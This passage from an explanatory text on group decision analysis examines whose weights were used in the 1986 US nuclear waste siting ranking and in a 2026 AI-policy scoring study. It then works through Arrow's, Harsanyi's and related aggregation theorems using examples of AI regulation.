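Leaving people to write their own lists doesn't solve the problem either. Morton and Fasolo cite research in which people came up with only about half of the objectives they recognised as relevant when they saw a full list. An analyst therefore has to offer some prompts, and could test their influence by asking the same group to weight both a short list and a detailed one. If the total weight on catastrophe differs between the two, the group should discuss the difference before anyone calculates a score.

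## Whose weights were used in nuclear waste siting and in an AI policy study

An analyst with good questions still has to decide whom to ask. In 1986 the US government asked four of its own managers to set the trade-offs for choosing nuclear waste sites, then only partly followed the resulting ranking. Forty years later, researchers scored packages of AI policies with weights they had chosen themselves. The best package contained between one and fifteen measures, depending on the weights.

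### Five sites for nuclear waste

In the 1980s the United States was looking for a place to bury its most radioactive waste, mainly used fuel from power stations. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the Secretary of Energy to nominate at least five sites and recommend three of them to the president for detailed study, which would include sinking shafts to the depth of the repository. The Department of Energy expected each study to cost more than $500 million. It nominated three sites in salt (Richton Dome in Mississippi, Deaf Smith County in Texas and Davis Canyon in Utah), one in basalt at Hanford in Washington State, and one in tuff, a rock made of volcanic ash, at Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

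In December 1984 the department published draft rankings that used three simple methods: averaging each site's ranks, comparing sites in pairs, and a weighted sum. It received more than 20,000 comments on the drafts. The Board on Radioactive Waste Management, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, called the comparison "unsatisfactory, inadequate, undocumented, and biased" in a letter that the Department of Energy (1986) reprinted.

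The board objected that the department had scored features such as groundwater and rock chemistry as if they were independent, although they work together to contain waste, and had given them the same weights at every site. Nobody could tell who had assigned the ratings or the weights. The department had also counted missing information against a site, so the Utah site ranked very low on land ownership only because nobody knew whether the department could acquire the land from another federal agency. And it had given 51 percent of the weight to safety after the repository closed and 49 percent to everything before, although its own rules gave "primary significance" to the period after closure.

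The Department of Energy dropped two of the methods and rebuilt the third as a full multi-attribute utility analysis. The department's *A Methodology for Aiding Repository Siting Decisions* (1985) assigned the facts to technical experts and the preferences to policymakers, because weighing the values of the people affected was the policymakers' job.

About 60 people took part. Six panels of specialists estimated the effects of a repository at each site, and four senior managers in the department's waste office answered the questions about trade-offs. Neither group saw the other's answers until the analysts combined them, which made it harder for anyone to adjust an answer to help a favourite site.

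The managers' answers put every harm before closure into dollars. Avoiding 50 expected deaths among the public was worth $200 million, or $4 million a death. Avoiding the worst social and economic disruption on the scale was worth $500 million, the worst damage to scenery $100 million, the worst harm to wildlife $30 million and the worst damage to archaeological sites $20 million. The analysts expressed some of these sums in more familiar terms. For example, if 50,000 people lived near the repository, $500 million came to $10,000 per person.

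The separation of facts from values was less complete than it looked. The specialists used a figure of 280 deaths for a given dose of radiation to the population, although a more recent analysis suggested 190. The department explained that it had kept the higher figure to reflect the importance of radiation safety, which put a value judgement inside an estimate. The specialists also built the scales, so they made trade-offs before any manager answered a question. A sample scale in the 1986 report, for example, gives the same score to losing 640 acres of productive wetland as to harming 30 members of a rare species.

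### The ranking and what drove it

The table shows the total harm and cost before closure at each site, in millions of dollars at the managers' trade-offs. Lower is better.

| Site | Rock | Harm to people, nature and communities | Building and transport costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain | Tuff | 154 | 8,900 | 9,054 |
| Richton Dome | Salt | 203 | 9,970 | 10,173 |
| Deaf Smith | Salt | 193 | 10,620 | 10,813 |
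| Davis Canyon | Salt | 300 | 11,640 | 11,940 |
| Hanford | Basalt | 142 | 14,350 | 14,492 |

Hanford did the least harm but ranked last because it was the most expensive. The sites differed by at most $158 million in harm and by more than $5 billion in cost. The department's siting rules put costs among the least important factors, and the managers had adjusted their answers to match, so costs counted for slightly less than they otherwise would have. Costs still decided the ranking, because a factor's weight has to reflect how much the options differ on that factor, and the sites differed enormously in cost. Earlier screening had removed sites based on apparent safety and not on cost, so the remaining sites could differ mainly in cost.

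Hanford would have matched Richton Dome only if the managers had valued all the non-cost harms about 72 times as highly as they did. Raising only the value of a life would have put Hanford further behind, because it also had the most expected deaths.

Safety after closure hardly affected the order either. The specialists expected every site to perform far better than the legal limit for 100,000 years, and four of the five were almost indistinguishable. The department therefore did not have to choose one weight for this period. It tried every weight from 0 to 1, and the order in the table stayed the same for weights up to 0.99.

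On these scales, a weight of 0.5 for safety after closure implied accepting 3.8 cancer deaths while the repository was operating to avoid one after it closed. Treating the two deaths as equally bad required a weight of 0.21, not the neutral-sounding 0.5. A weight of 0.99 implied accepting 372 deaths during operation to avoid one after closure. The department thought nobody could reasonably hold that view, which is itself a value judgement, though probably a widely shared one.

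The weight mattered only if Yucca Mountain's geology turned out much worse than expected. Under pessimistic assumptions, it lost first place at a weight of about 0.2 and dropped out of the top three at about 0.35. At a weight of 0.35, avoiding one later death was worth about as much as avoiding two earlier ones.

The department also tried leaving whole goals out, as people with very different values might want.

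| What counts | Top three sites |
|---|---|
| Everything, at the managers' trade-offs | Yucca Mountain, Richton Dome, Deaf Smith |
| Everything except costs, with a weight below about 0.57 on safety after closure | Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith, Hanford |
| Everything except costs, with a higher weight on safety after closure | Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith, Richton Dome |
| Health and safety only | Richton Dome, Deaf Smith, Davis Canyon |

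Deaf Smith ranks in the top three in every row, but never first. People who disagreed about whether money should count could still have agreed to study that site.

### The choice of 28 May 1986

On 28 May 1986, Secretary of Energy John Herrington recommended Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith and Hanford. He left out the second-ranked site and included Hanford, which ranked last.

The department's report had already given a reason to depart from the ranking. The department was choosing three sites to study, not one to build on, and sites in the same rock might share a flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that each type of rock has an independent 10 per cent chance of hiding a flaw that rules out every site in it. Studying Yucca Mountain and two salt sites then leaves a 1 per cent chance that all three fail, while studying one site in each of three rocks cuts that to 0.1 per cent. The ranking could not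 reflect this benefit of diversity because it scored each site separately.

This is a good argument for including Hanford, the only basalt site, but it does not explain why Herrington chose Deaf Smith over Richton Dome, which was also in salt and ranked higher. The three sites he chose are the top three in the second row of the table, where costs are ignored. His choice therefore fits weights quite different from the managers', though that doesn't show he used them.

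The board reviewed the method shortly before the decision and was much happier with it than a year earlier. It found the approach appropriate, praised the care behind it and saw no sign of bias. It also thought the method was more useful for showing what a decision depended on than for making the decision. But the board was disappointed that the department had twice ignored its advice to bring outside experts into the scoring, and it suggested that the department could also have drawn on value judgements from various sources outside its own staff. The board's approval covered only the method, because it had asked not to see the final ranking and had reviewed the pre-closure results for only one site.

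Nevada, Texas and Washington all challenged the decision in court. On the day it announced the decision, the department had also suspended its search for a second repository in eastern and midwestern states, and critics suspected that politics had shaped both decisions. In December 1987 Congress amended the act and directed the department to study only Yucca Mountain. The analysis had ranked that site first, but Congress did not adopt the analysis or anyone's trade-offs. Nevada, whose residents had supplied none of the weights, continued to oppose the repository for decades.

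### Scoring packages of AI policies

The AI study also combined expert judgement with a formula, but it involved the public as well. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) examined three harms that generative AI might cause through the news media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. The possible remedies came from an earlier study by Barnett and colleagues, in which laypeople proposed who should do what. The 31 remedies for manipulation alone can be combined in more than two billion ways.

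The researchers gave each package of measures a score:

score = α × harm reduction − β × cost + γ × public support

The weights α, β and γ add up to 1. The method gets a score for a package in four steps.

1. **Harm reduction.** The researchers started with three short stories about each harm, set in the United States in 2029. An AI model, OpenAI's o3-mini, rewrote the stories as if the package had become law. The model then rated the old and new stories from 1 to 5 for how severe the harm was and how many people it affected. The fall in the ratings counted as harm reduction, with severity weighted at 0.65 and the number of people at 0.35.
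2. **Cost.** The four authors rated each measure from 1 (affordable within existing budgets) to 3 (needing a lot of new money or a major change in operations). If any of them thought a measure was legally or technically impossible, it got a 4 and dropped out. The package's cost was the sum of its measures' costs.
3. **Public support.** In the earlier study, laypeople had rated their agreement with each measure from 1 to 7 and its priority from 1 to 3. The researchers multiplied the two average ratings, so the most a measure could get was 21. The package's support was the average over its measures.
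4. **A common scale.** The researchers scored 1,000 random packages and expressed each component as the number of standard deviations above or below their average. (A standard deviation is a measure of how spread out a set of numbers is.)

Testing every package would have cost too much, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution. It starts with random packages, combines the high-scoring ones, occasionally adds or removes a measure at random, and repeats until the scores stop improving. This method finds good packages but not necessarily the best one. Each search took a couple of days and cost between $60 and $180.

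The researchers ran the search with seven sets of weights. The table gives the averages across the three harms.

| Weights (harm reduction, cost, public support) | Measures in the best package | Fall in severity, in points on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 1.28 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 11 | 1.76 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 5 | 1.58 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 3 | 1.67 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 7 | 1.73 |
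| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 2 | 1.19 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 2 | 1.42 |

With equal weights, the best package never contained more than two measures. For political manipulation, the only measure was transparency from technology companies about how they collect and use data. When only harm reduction counted, packages contained between 7 and 15 measures, often including some that the authors considered impossible. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, packages contained between 3 and 8 measures, nearly all of them popular and either cheap or moderately priced.

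The three-measure packages in the table's fourth row achieved 95 per cent of the fall in severity that eleven measures did, so a policymaker who cares more about harm may not need to pass many more laws. These packages also did better than the five-measure packages in the third row, which the formula had chosen partly for their popularity.

### Testing the formula

The packages are small partly because of how the scores are combined. Costs are summed, so every extra measure makes a package look worse on cost. Public support is averaged, so an extra measure raises it only if that measure is more popular than the average of those already in the package. For manipulation, the most popular measure, data transparency, scores 19.74, and the next, openness about any use of AI in news stories, scores 18.90. Their average is 19.32, so passing both counts as less popular than passing data transparency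 alone, even though the public wants both. Adding the scores would have given 38.64.

Barnett and colleagues used an average because a sum would have rewarded choosing every measure. Their reason is sound, but the average has the opposite bias, so two of the three terms favour short packages. The finding that equal weights lead to one or two measures is therefore weak evidence about what a government with balanced priorities should do.

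The weights are also hard to interpret because they are not swing weights. A weight of 0.33 on public support applies to a difference of one standard deviation among random packages, and nobody asked whether that difference was worth as much as one standard deviation of cost.

The published ratings for manipulation show how much this matters. The researchers counted 22 workable measures, and their random packages held about seven on average. If every random package held exactly seven, average support would be about 15.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.85, and the most popular measure on its own would be more than four standard deviations above average. With fourteen measures per package, average support would vary less between packages, and the same measure would be about nine standard deviations above average. Public support would then count for about twice as much, even with its weight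 unchanged, because of a technical choice that no stakeholder would notice.

Including public support in the formula may also count some harm reduction twice. People who want newspapers to check facts presumably expect fact-checking to reduce manipulation, which the formula's first term already counts. But support could matter separately, for example if unpopular laws are harder to enforce.

Harm reduction is the least certain part. In the first set of stories, six or seven people rated each one, and their agreement was 0.07 on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. The researchers then recruited 109 Americans to rate 18 stories, with about 36 people rating each story. The AI's ratings followed this larger group's averages fairly well, with correlations of 0.79 for severity and 0.71 for the number of people affected, but they were less accurate for stories that people disagreed about more.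 The AI therefore predicts an average, and the low agreement suggests that many individuals saw the harm quite differently.

The formula also uses the change between two ratings, which is harder to get right than a single rating. To check the changes, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude models rate the same stories. Claude's ratings were consistently lower, but the changes between them were not significantly different.

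Even accurate ratings would measure only how people perceive a story. In one published example, a journalist has lost her job to AI, and the proposed policies strengthen the human element in journalism and limit AI in news stories. In the rewritten story, the newspaper is warmer and its readers are happier, but the journalist still doesn't have her old job back. A reader could easily find this version less grim even though the policies had done nothing for her. The ratings also depend on whether the AI writes a story in which the policies work, and it has no special knowledge of whether they would.

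The researchers acknowledge most of these limits. They call the study a proof of concept, stress that it measures perceived rather than actual harm reduction, and intend its suggestions as a starting point for further review. They tested the method themselves, without policymakers. The laypeople were recruited online and were not a representative sample, and the cost scale combined legal, political and technical obstacles into one number. The researchers also say that future versions should protect minorities, for example by guaranteeing every group a minimum benefit.

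The method has an advantage over adding up scores for separate measures because it rates each package as a whole and can in principle detect when two measures overlap. Its weights are also visible, so a critic can change them and run the search again, as the seven rows of the table show.

### Who should answer the questions

In both cases the people who ran the analysis set the weights. The usual defence of this is that somebody has to decide, and that officials are accountable because courts and elected politicians can overrule them, as Congress did in 1987. The Department of Energy's *Overview of the Decision-Aiding Methodology* accepted that weights were "likely to vary from person to person" and dealt with this by testing other values.

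But the four managers had interests too, since they worked for the office that had to build the repository on time and within budget. Electricity companies paid for it through a fee on nuclear power, so a cheaper site saved customers across the country a little money, while the disruption fell on one county. A resident of that county might have wanted far more than $10,000 to put up with the disruption. The managers' figure may have been reasonable, but they had no way of knowing whether the people affected would accept it.

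A facilitated meeting, like the decision conferences that British officials hold, would include more interests and let people question each other's assumptions. It works best when participants share an employer or at least a goal, which gives them some reason to settle on one set of weights. People who disagree as much as Sacks and Casar would be unlikely to do so. A facilitator could push them towards a middle figure, but it would represent neither of their views and would hide the size of their disagreement.

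A citizens' panel has less at stake than a developer or a regulator, and more legitimacy than a handful of researchers. Barnett and colleagues recommend a representative sample of the people affected, with experts judging costs and feasibility. But it is hard to decide who is affected. A national panel on nuclear waste would have included few Nevadans, and a Nevada panel would have had little reason to care about costs. A frontier AI panel drawn from one country would leave out almost everyone who would suffer if a model caused a catastrophe abroad.

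A citizens' panel can also lose influence before it starts, if experts first remove options they consider infeasible. Barnett and colleagues suggest that governments could have experts remove impossible measures, search for packages that reduce harm, estimate costs, and then let the public vote. In their own study, any one of the four researchers could remove a measure, and the removed measures included a government ban on AI. Laypeople had rated that ban lowest of all 31 measures for manipulation, so removing it made little difference there. In the dispute over pacing, an expert who considered a permanent ban on superintelligence infeasible could remove Casar's preferred option before any citizen weighed it.

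The last of the four arrangements is to score the options separately with each group's weights. This takes more work and doesn't produce a decision, but it shows everyone what they are disagreeing about. If the energy department had done this in 1986, it could have told Washington State which trade-offs would keep Hanford off the list, and officials who chose Hanford anyway would have had to defend different trade-offs. This arrangement seems the best for AI interventions, provided that an accountable official then makes the choice and publishes the trade-offs it implies.

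### The incentive to exaggerate

Separate scores also give people less reason to lie. If a government combines several groups' weights into one set, each group can gain by overstating its own.

Suppose the government in the four-option example averages the weights of the developers, the regulators and the citizens' panel. The first row of the table shows the totals if everyone answers honestly. In the second row, the panel claims to care only about catastrophe. In the third, the developers respond by claiming to care only about speed.

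| Answers | Outside audits | Incident reporting | Mandatory waiting period | Voluntary safety policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 54.7 | 57.3 | 46.7 | 32.0 |
| Panel exaggerates | 55.3 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 27.3 |
| Panel and developers exaggerate | 52.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 | 42.7 |

The panel's exaggeration moves the waiting period from third place to first, giving the panel an option worth 70 by its real weights instead of one worth 42. The developers' reply puts incident reporting back on top. The outcome is then the same as if everyone had been honest, but the government no longer knows what either group wants. It cannot tell, for instance, that the developers would give up some speed for a large enough cut in risk.

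Using the median answer for each goal instead of the average makes it harder to shift the weights by exaggerating. With honest answers, the median weights are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, which become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 when scaled to add up to 1, and audits and reporting tie at 55. The weights stay the same if the panel exaggerates, because making an extreme answer more extreme doesn't move the median. The drawback is that a group with strong and sincere views has no more influence than one with mild views on the same side.

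The energy department's rule that managers could not see the estimates for each site also offers some protection, since people who don't know how the options score can't easily tell which exaggeration would help them. The rule would work less well for AI, because a developer doesn't need a table of scores to know that a waiting period would slow it down. It also wouldn't stop groups from exaggerating the facts. A developer that could not overstate the value of speed could still claim that audits would take 90 days instead of 54, which on the example's scale would cut the audits' speed score from 40 to 0.

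## Combining groups that disagree about values and facts

A government that scores the interventions separately for each group but can pass only one law still has to make one choice from three sets of totals. When the government in the earlier example averaged the groups' weights, it assumed that a point on the developers' scale was equal to a point on the panel's. Nothing in the groups' answers supports this assumption, so officials may hope to avoid it.

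### Rankings alone

Officials could ask each group only for a ranking. Suppose the groups ranked three of the interventions differently from before:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Incident reporting | Outside audits | Waiting period |
| Regulators | Outside audits | Waiting period | Incident reporting |
| Citizens' panel | Waiting period | Incident reporting | Outside audits |

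Two of the three groups prefer reporting to audits, two prefer audits to the waiting period, and two prefer the waiting period to reporting. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever option the government picks, two groups would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that it is not peculiar to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions on a method that turns individual rankings into a group ranking:

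- It works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
- It always produces a ranking and never a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking prefers it too. This is the Pareto condition.
- Nobody is a dictator, whose preference the group ranking always follows.
- The order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

With three or more options, no method meets all five.

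The last condition is the least obvious, but an example from the encyclopedia shows its purpose. Suppose officials give four points for a first place, three for a second, two for a third and one for a last. The developers rank audits first, then reporting, the waiting period and voluntary policies. The other two groups agree, except that they put reporting ahead of audits. Reporting wins by 11 points to 10. If the developers move reporting to the bottom of their list, it falls to 9 points and audits win, although no group has changed its mind about whether audits are better than reporting.

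Even under Arrow's theorem, some sets of rankings cause no trouble. In the original four-option example, reporting beats each of the others in a majority vote. But a government that chooses its procedure before it knows what the groups think cannot count on their rankings producing such a winner.

Relaxing the conditions is of limited help. Allan Gibbard studied methods whose strict preferences never form a circle but whose ties need not carry over, so A can tie with B and B with C without A tying with C. He found that some set of people must then each hold a veto over every comparison. If all three groups in the four-option example held one, the method would settle only that reporting beats voluntary policies.

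Grades are more promising than rankings. Suppose each group grades each intervention "good", "acceptable" or "poor", and the government uses the median grade. With an odd number of groups, this method satisfies suitably reworded versions of all five conditions. But it works only if the groups use the words in the same way. If "acceptable" is faint praise from a developer and high praise from a campaigner, the grades provide no more information than rankings, and a result similar to Arrow's applies.

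The theorem also applies with goals in place of people. An analyst who knew only how the four interventions ranked on catastrophe, everyday harm and speed would face the same impossibility. Swing weights avoid this because a group can judge how much speed it would give up for a lower risk of catastrophe, but no group can compare its own gains with another group's losses in this way.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

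Arrow deliberately used only rankings. He thought people's preferences might well differ in strength, but wrote that adding one person's utility to another's "seems to make no sense". Amartya Sen later showed that numerical utilities alone do not avoid Arrow's impossibility result. Avoiding it also requires interpersonal comparisons, which are judgements that a gain to one person or group matters more or less than a gain to another.

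John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain assumptions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem assumes that the members and the group all choose between gambles consistently, as expected utility theory requires, and that everyone accepts the same probabilities. It also assumes a version of the Pareto condition, under which the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are.

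Baucells and Sarin (2002), in *Group Decisions with Multiple Criteria*, give an example that shows why other formulas fail. Two people value sums of money between $0, which has a utility of 0, and $1,000, which has a utility of 1. One values $200 at 0.20 and $500 at 0.50, and the other values them at 0.40 and 0.75. They agree that, as a pair, they will value $500 at 0.55. That counts the first person's utility four times as heavily as the second's, so a weighted sum gives $200 a value of 0.24. Suppose they settle on 0.32 instead, and then have to choose between two gambles:

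| Gamble | First person | Second person | The pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of $500, otherwise nothing | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 75% chance of $200, 12% chance of $1,000, otherwise nothing | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

Each of them prefers the gamble on $500, but their joint numbers favour the other one.

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine how much weight each group should get. A utility scale has no natural unit, so multiplying all of one group's utilities by ten changes none of its choices. But it makes the group count ten times as much in an unweighted sum.

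### What a point is worth

In the four-option example, the result depends heavily on the unit. Averaging the three groups' totals puts incident reporting first, with 57.3 against 54.7 for audits. A government could also protect the worst-off group by choosing the option whose lowest total is highest, a rule in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls. The lowest total is 50 for audits (from the developers) and 42 for reporting (from the panel), so audits rank first under this rule.

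Both results assume that moving all the goals together from their worst levels to their best is worth the same to each group. The government could equally assume that moving one goal, such as everyday harm, from its worst level to its best is worth the same to each. The developers and the panel give everyday harm a weight of 0.2 and the regulators give it 0.4, so the government would then double the developers' and the panel's totals before averaging. The table gives the averages under each assumption, rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

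| Swing that is worth the same to each group | Outside audits | Incident reporting | Waiting period | Voluntary policies | Choice under the worst-off rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three goals together | 54.7 | 57.3 | 46.7 | 32.0 | Outside audits |
| Preventing catastrophe | 53.6 | 60.6 | 41.3 | 37.2 | Waiting period |
| Preventing everyday harm | 54.4 | 56.0 | 48.0 | 32.8 | Incident reporting |
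| Development speed | 56.5 | 51.3 | 56.5 | 22.8 | Incident reporting |

If swings on speed are counted as equal, audits and the waiting period tie for first place. The worst-off rule is even less stable, and it also assumes that the groups are equally badly off when every goal is at its worst level. These results are not instances of Arrow's theorem, which is about rankings. Once the government has fixed the units, either rule gives a clear answer, but the groups' weights cannot be used to determine which row is right.

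The panel gives speed a weight of only 0.1. That could mean that a 90-day delay hardly affects its members, or that it hurts them as much as developers but they care enormously about avoiding catastrophe. The last row of the table is reasonable under the second explanation but absurd under the first. Deciding which is right requires evidence other than the weights, such as how many people a delay would harm and how badly.

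Giving the three groups equal shares is also a choice, since there are far more citizens than developers. If the government gave the panel a larger share and split the rest evenly between the other two groups, reporting would win as long as the panel's share was below about 43 per cent. Audits would win from there to 60 per cent, and the waiting period would win above that. A government that weighted the groups by population would therefore choose the waiting period.

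### Settling the weights in pairs

Baucells and Sarin offer a way to set the weights without getting every group to agree at once. They extend the Pareto condition to coalitions, so that if two separate sets of people each prefer an option, the two sets together must prefer it. They also assume that any two people can reach a compromise. Two compromises are then enough for three groups, and each can be about a single number.

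Suppose the developers and the regulators discuss only the weight on speed. The developers want 0.5, the regulators want 0.2, and they settle on 0.3. Because 0.3 is twice as close to the regulators' figure as to the developers', the regulators count for twice as much as the developers. The regulators and the panel then discuss only the weight on catastrophe. The regulators want 0.4, the panel wants 0.7, and they settle on 0.5, so the regulators also count for twice as much as the panel. The shares are therefore 25 per cent for the developers, 50 for the regulators and 25 for the panel. These shares give joint weights of 0.45 for catastrophe, 0.30 for everyday harm and 0.25 for speed, and incident reporting scores 59 against 55 for audits.

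The two deals imply that the developers and the panel count equally, even though they never had to meet, so as a pair they would put a weight of 0.3 on speed. If they met and settled on 0.2 instead, the panel would count three times as much as the developers. The three deals would then contradict each other, like exchange rates that let a trader profit by changing dollars into euros, euros into yen and yen back into dollars.

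A group that concedes on speed therefore concedes on everything else in the same proportion. The developers can't refuse to concede on speed and offer larger concessions on catastrophe instead, which is how most negotiators would expect to reach a deal. Baucells and Sarin recommend showing people the weights and the ranking that their compromise implies, and letting them renegotiate it.

The assumption that any pair can compromise matters most. It may hold for a marketing department and a research department in one company, the kind of case Baucells and Sarin describe. It probably fails for people as far apart as Sacks and Casar, though groups like theirs might still bargain over a package.

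### Groups that look at different outcomes

So far the three groups have shared one table of scores, whereas people like Sacks and Casar count different outcomes.

In Keeney's *Foundations for Group Decision Analysis* (2013), the members of a group do not have to agree on a list of goals. Each member analyses the group's options separately, using their own list of consequences and their own view of which events might happen, and calculates an expected utility for each option. Keeney proved that if the members and the group accept certain assumptions, modelled on those for individual decisions, the group should rank the options by a weighted sum of those expected utilities.

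The groups do have to agree on the weights. Keeney bases these on interpersonal comparisons and on each member's relative importance or power. Including power is realistic, since a developer that can move its laboratory abroad has influence whether or not it should. But a ranking that reflects power shows what the groups are likely to accept, which may not be what is best for them.

### When groups disagree about the facts

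Keeney's method adds up the members' expected utilities, each of which reflects that member's own beliefs. Governments usually take facts and values from different people instead, as the US Department of Energy did when it compared nuclear waste sites. Many proposals for AI would likewise take facts from experts and values from the public. Separating facts from values in this way can lead a government to reject a law that everyone wants.

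Suppose a law would require new frontier models to pass a government test. The developers think there is a 10 per cent chance that the models are dangerous. They value the law at +1 if the models are safe, because a pass would reassure customers, and at −1 if they are dangerous, because the test would halt their products. The public thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of danger. It values the law at +1 if the models are dangerous, because the test would catch them, and at −1 if they are safe, because the test would delay them needlessly. Both groups value having no law at 0.

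| | Chance of danger | Value if safe | Value if dangerous | Expected value | After a cost of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 10% | +1 | −1 | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| Public | 90% | −1 | +1 | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| Average of the two | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

Both groups want the law, even after accounting for its cost. But a government that averages their beliefs and their values separately, then uses those averages to evaluate the law, would reject it.

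No expert estimate could change that result, because the averaged values are 0 whether the models are safe or dangerous. Using only the public's values does not solve the problem either. If an expert panel put the chance of danger at 30 per cent, the law would score 0.3 − 0.7 − 0.1 = −0.5 on those values, and the government would reject a law the public wants.

A different way of averaging would not help. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, considered every method that derives the group's beliefs only from individual beliefs and its values only from individual values. They required the group to adopt any belief that everyone shares, and never to choose an option when everyone prefers another. Only methods that adopt one person's beliefs as the group's meet both requirements. In the example,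 even adopting one side's beliefs is not enough to pass the law. If the government adopted the developers' 10 per cent and still averaged the values equally, the law would score −0.1 again. It would pass only if the developers' values also had a weight of more than about 56 per cent.

Philippe Mongin reached a similar conclusion in 1995 from the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty, and summarized it informally in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997). If a group must satisfy the same axioms as its members and follow every unanimous strict preference, one person's beliefs or one person's values have to prevail. No method can satisfy the stricter form of the Pareto condition, which also applies when some members are indifferent.

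Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish proved a version for two people in 1989. They assumed that an outcome is worth the same whatever else happens, which is doubtful for AI because money would be worth less after a catastrophe. In 1991 they dropped that assumption in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* and found that two people could still combine their preferences only under very restrictive conditions.

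Beliefs much less extreme than those in the example cause the same trouble. Suppose the developers put the chance of danger at 10 per cent and the public puts it at 20 per cent. Both think danger is unlikely, so they no longer back the same law for opposite reasons. Now add a lottery ticket that everyone agrees has a 40 per cent chance of winning. The developers put the chance that the models are dangerous or the ticket wins at 46 per cent, and the public puts it at 52 per cent. Because these estimates fall on opposite sides of 50 per cent, both groups could again support the same policy for opposite reasons if it depended on that combined event. The theorems require a method to handle every possible option, including laws like this that nobody would write, so real governments may meet the problem less often than the proofs suggest.

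The theorems are compatible with experts supplying facts. If the expert panel is right about the 30 per cent, the law would probably disappoint the public, and a public that accepted the estimate would oppose it. But the government cannot take facts from one group and values from another and describe the result as what people want. If the groups first accept the experts' probabilities, Harsanyi's conditions hold again and the conflict disappears. That is a good reason to publish and debate the estimates before anyone sets weights.

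### Agreement for opposite reasons

Many theorists think the Pareto condition is the assumption to drop. Mongin gives the example of a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some expect it to bring in so many foreign goods that it ends an old way of life they dislike. Others love that way of life and support the bridge because they expect very little traffic. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and argues that it gives an international donor no reason to pay for the bridge. The two groups' reasons conflict, so a donor who relied on them would have to decide which group was right.

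The testing law has the same structure and is in effect a bet between the two groups. If the models are safe, the developers gain 1 and the public loses 1. If they are dangerous, the public gains 1 and the developers lose 1. Both groups expect to win, but they cannot both be right, and the law brings a further loss of 0.1 either way. On this view, the government's −0.1 is the better guide.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) use a duel to make the same point in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. Each gentleman values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5, so he will fight only if he is more than about 83 per cent sure of winning. Both are at least 85 per cent sure, so both want to fight. If their beliefs and values are averaged, each man has an even chance of winning and the duel scores −2, below the 0 for not fighting.

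Gilboa and colleagues keep the Pareto condition only for choices where everyone agrees on how likely each possible result is. They proved that a group satisfies this restricted condition exactly when its values are a weighted sum of its members' values and its probabilities are a weighted sum of their probabilities. Earlier theorems had seemed to rule out this separate averaging. Gilboa and colleagues also found the result politically encouraging, because a government told that nobody can combine everyone's preferences might feel free to ignore minorities. They argue that two men's agreement to a duel does not justify it when each agrees because he expects to win, though they do not claim that the duel should not take place.

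Mongin goes further and denies that unanimous support settles the matter even when everyone agrees on the facts. In another version of the bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second, but each thinks the bridge is worth it overall. Mongin's view seems too strict. Large developers might back a licensing law mainly because it keeps out competitors, and the public might back it because it makes AI safer, with both groups aware of both effects. Most people would call that a compromise, and few laws would survive if everyone had to support them for the same reason.

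Even shared beliefs can mislead a group when its members have different evidence. In Mongin's example, two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains a few white balls among many black ones. Each sees only their own ball and says whether the number of white balls drawn is probably even (none or two). Someone who draws a white ball will say no, because the other ball is probably black, which would make the total one. If both say no, an observer can work out that both drew white, so the total is two and their shared answer is wrong.

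Averaging safety inspectors' estimates can understate a danger. Suppose a model is dangerous only if it has two faults, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being present, and each inspector can check for only one of them. An inspector who finds a fault puts the danger at 10 per cent, and one who finds nothing puts it at zero. If both report 10 per cent, both faults are present and the model is certainly dangerous, but a regulator who averages the reports gets 10 per cent. The inspectors can correct this by hearing each other's estimates and revising their own, which is a good argument for surveys that let experts do so, as the 2026 risk survey by Saeri and colleagues did.

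### Learning from a test

*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) examines another weakness of averaging probabilities. The result can depend on whether the averaging happens before or after the groups update on new evidence. Suppose developers think a model is 10 per cent likely to be dangerous, and the public thinks it is 90 per cent likely. The government runs a test that dangerous models fail 80 per cent of the time and safe ones 20 per cent of the time, and the model fails. If the government averages the beliefs first, it starts at 50 per cent and Bayes' rule raises that to 80. If each group updates first, the developers move to about 31 per cent and the public to about 97, for an average of 64. If a law halted every model with an estimated probability of danger above 70 per cent, a company could avoid the halt by releasing its test results before the government combined the estimates.

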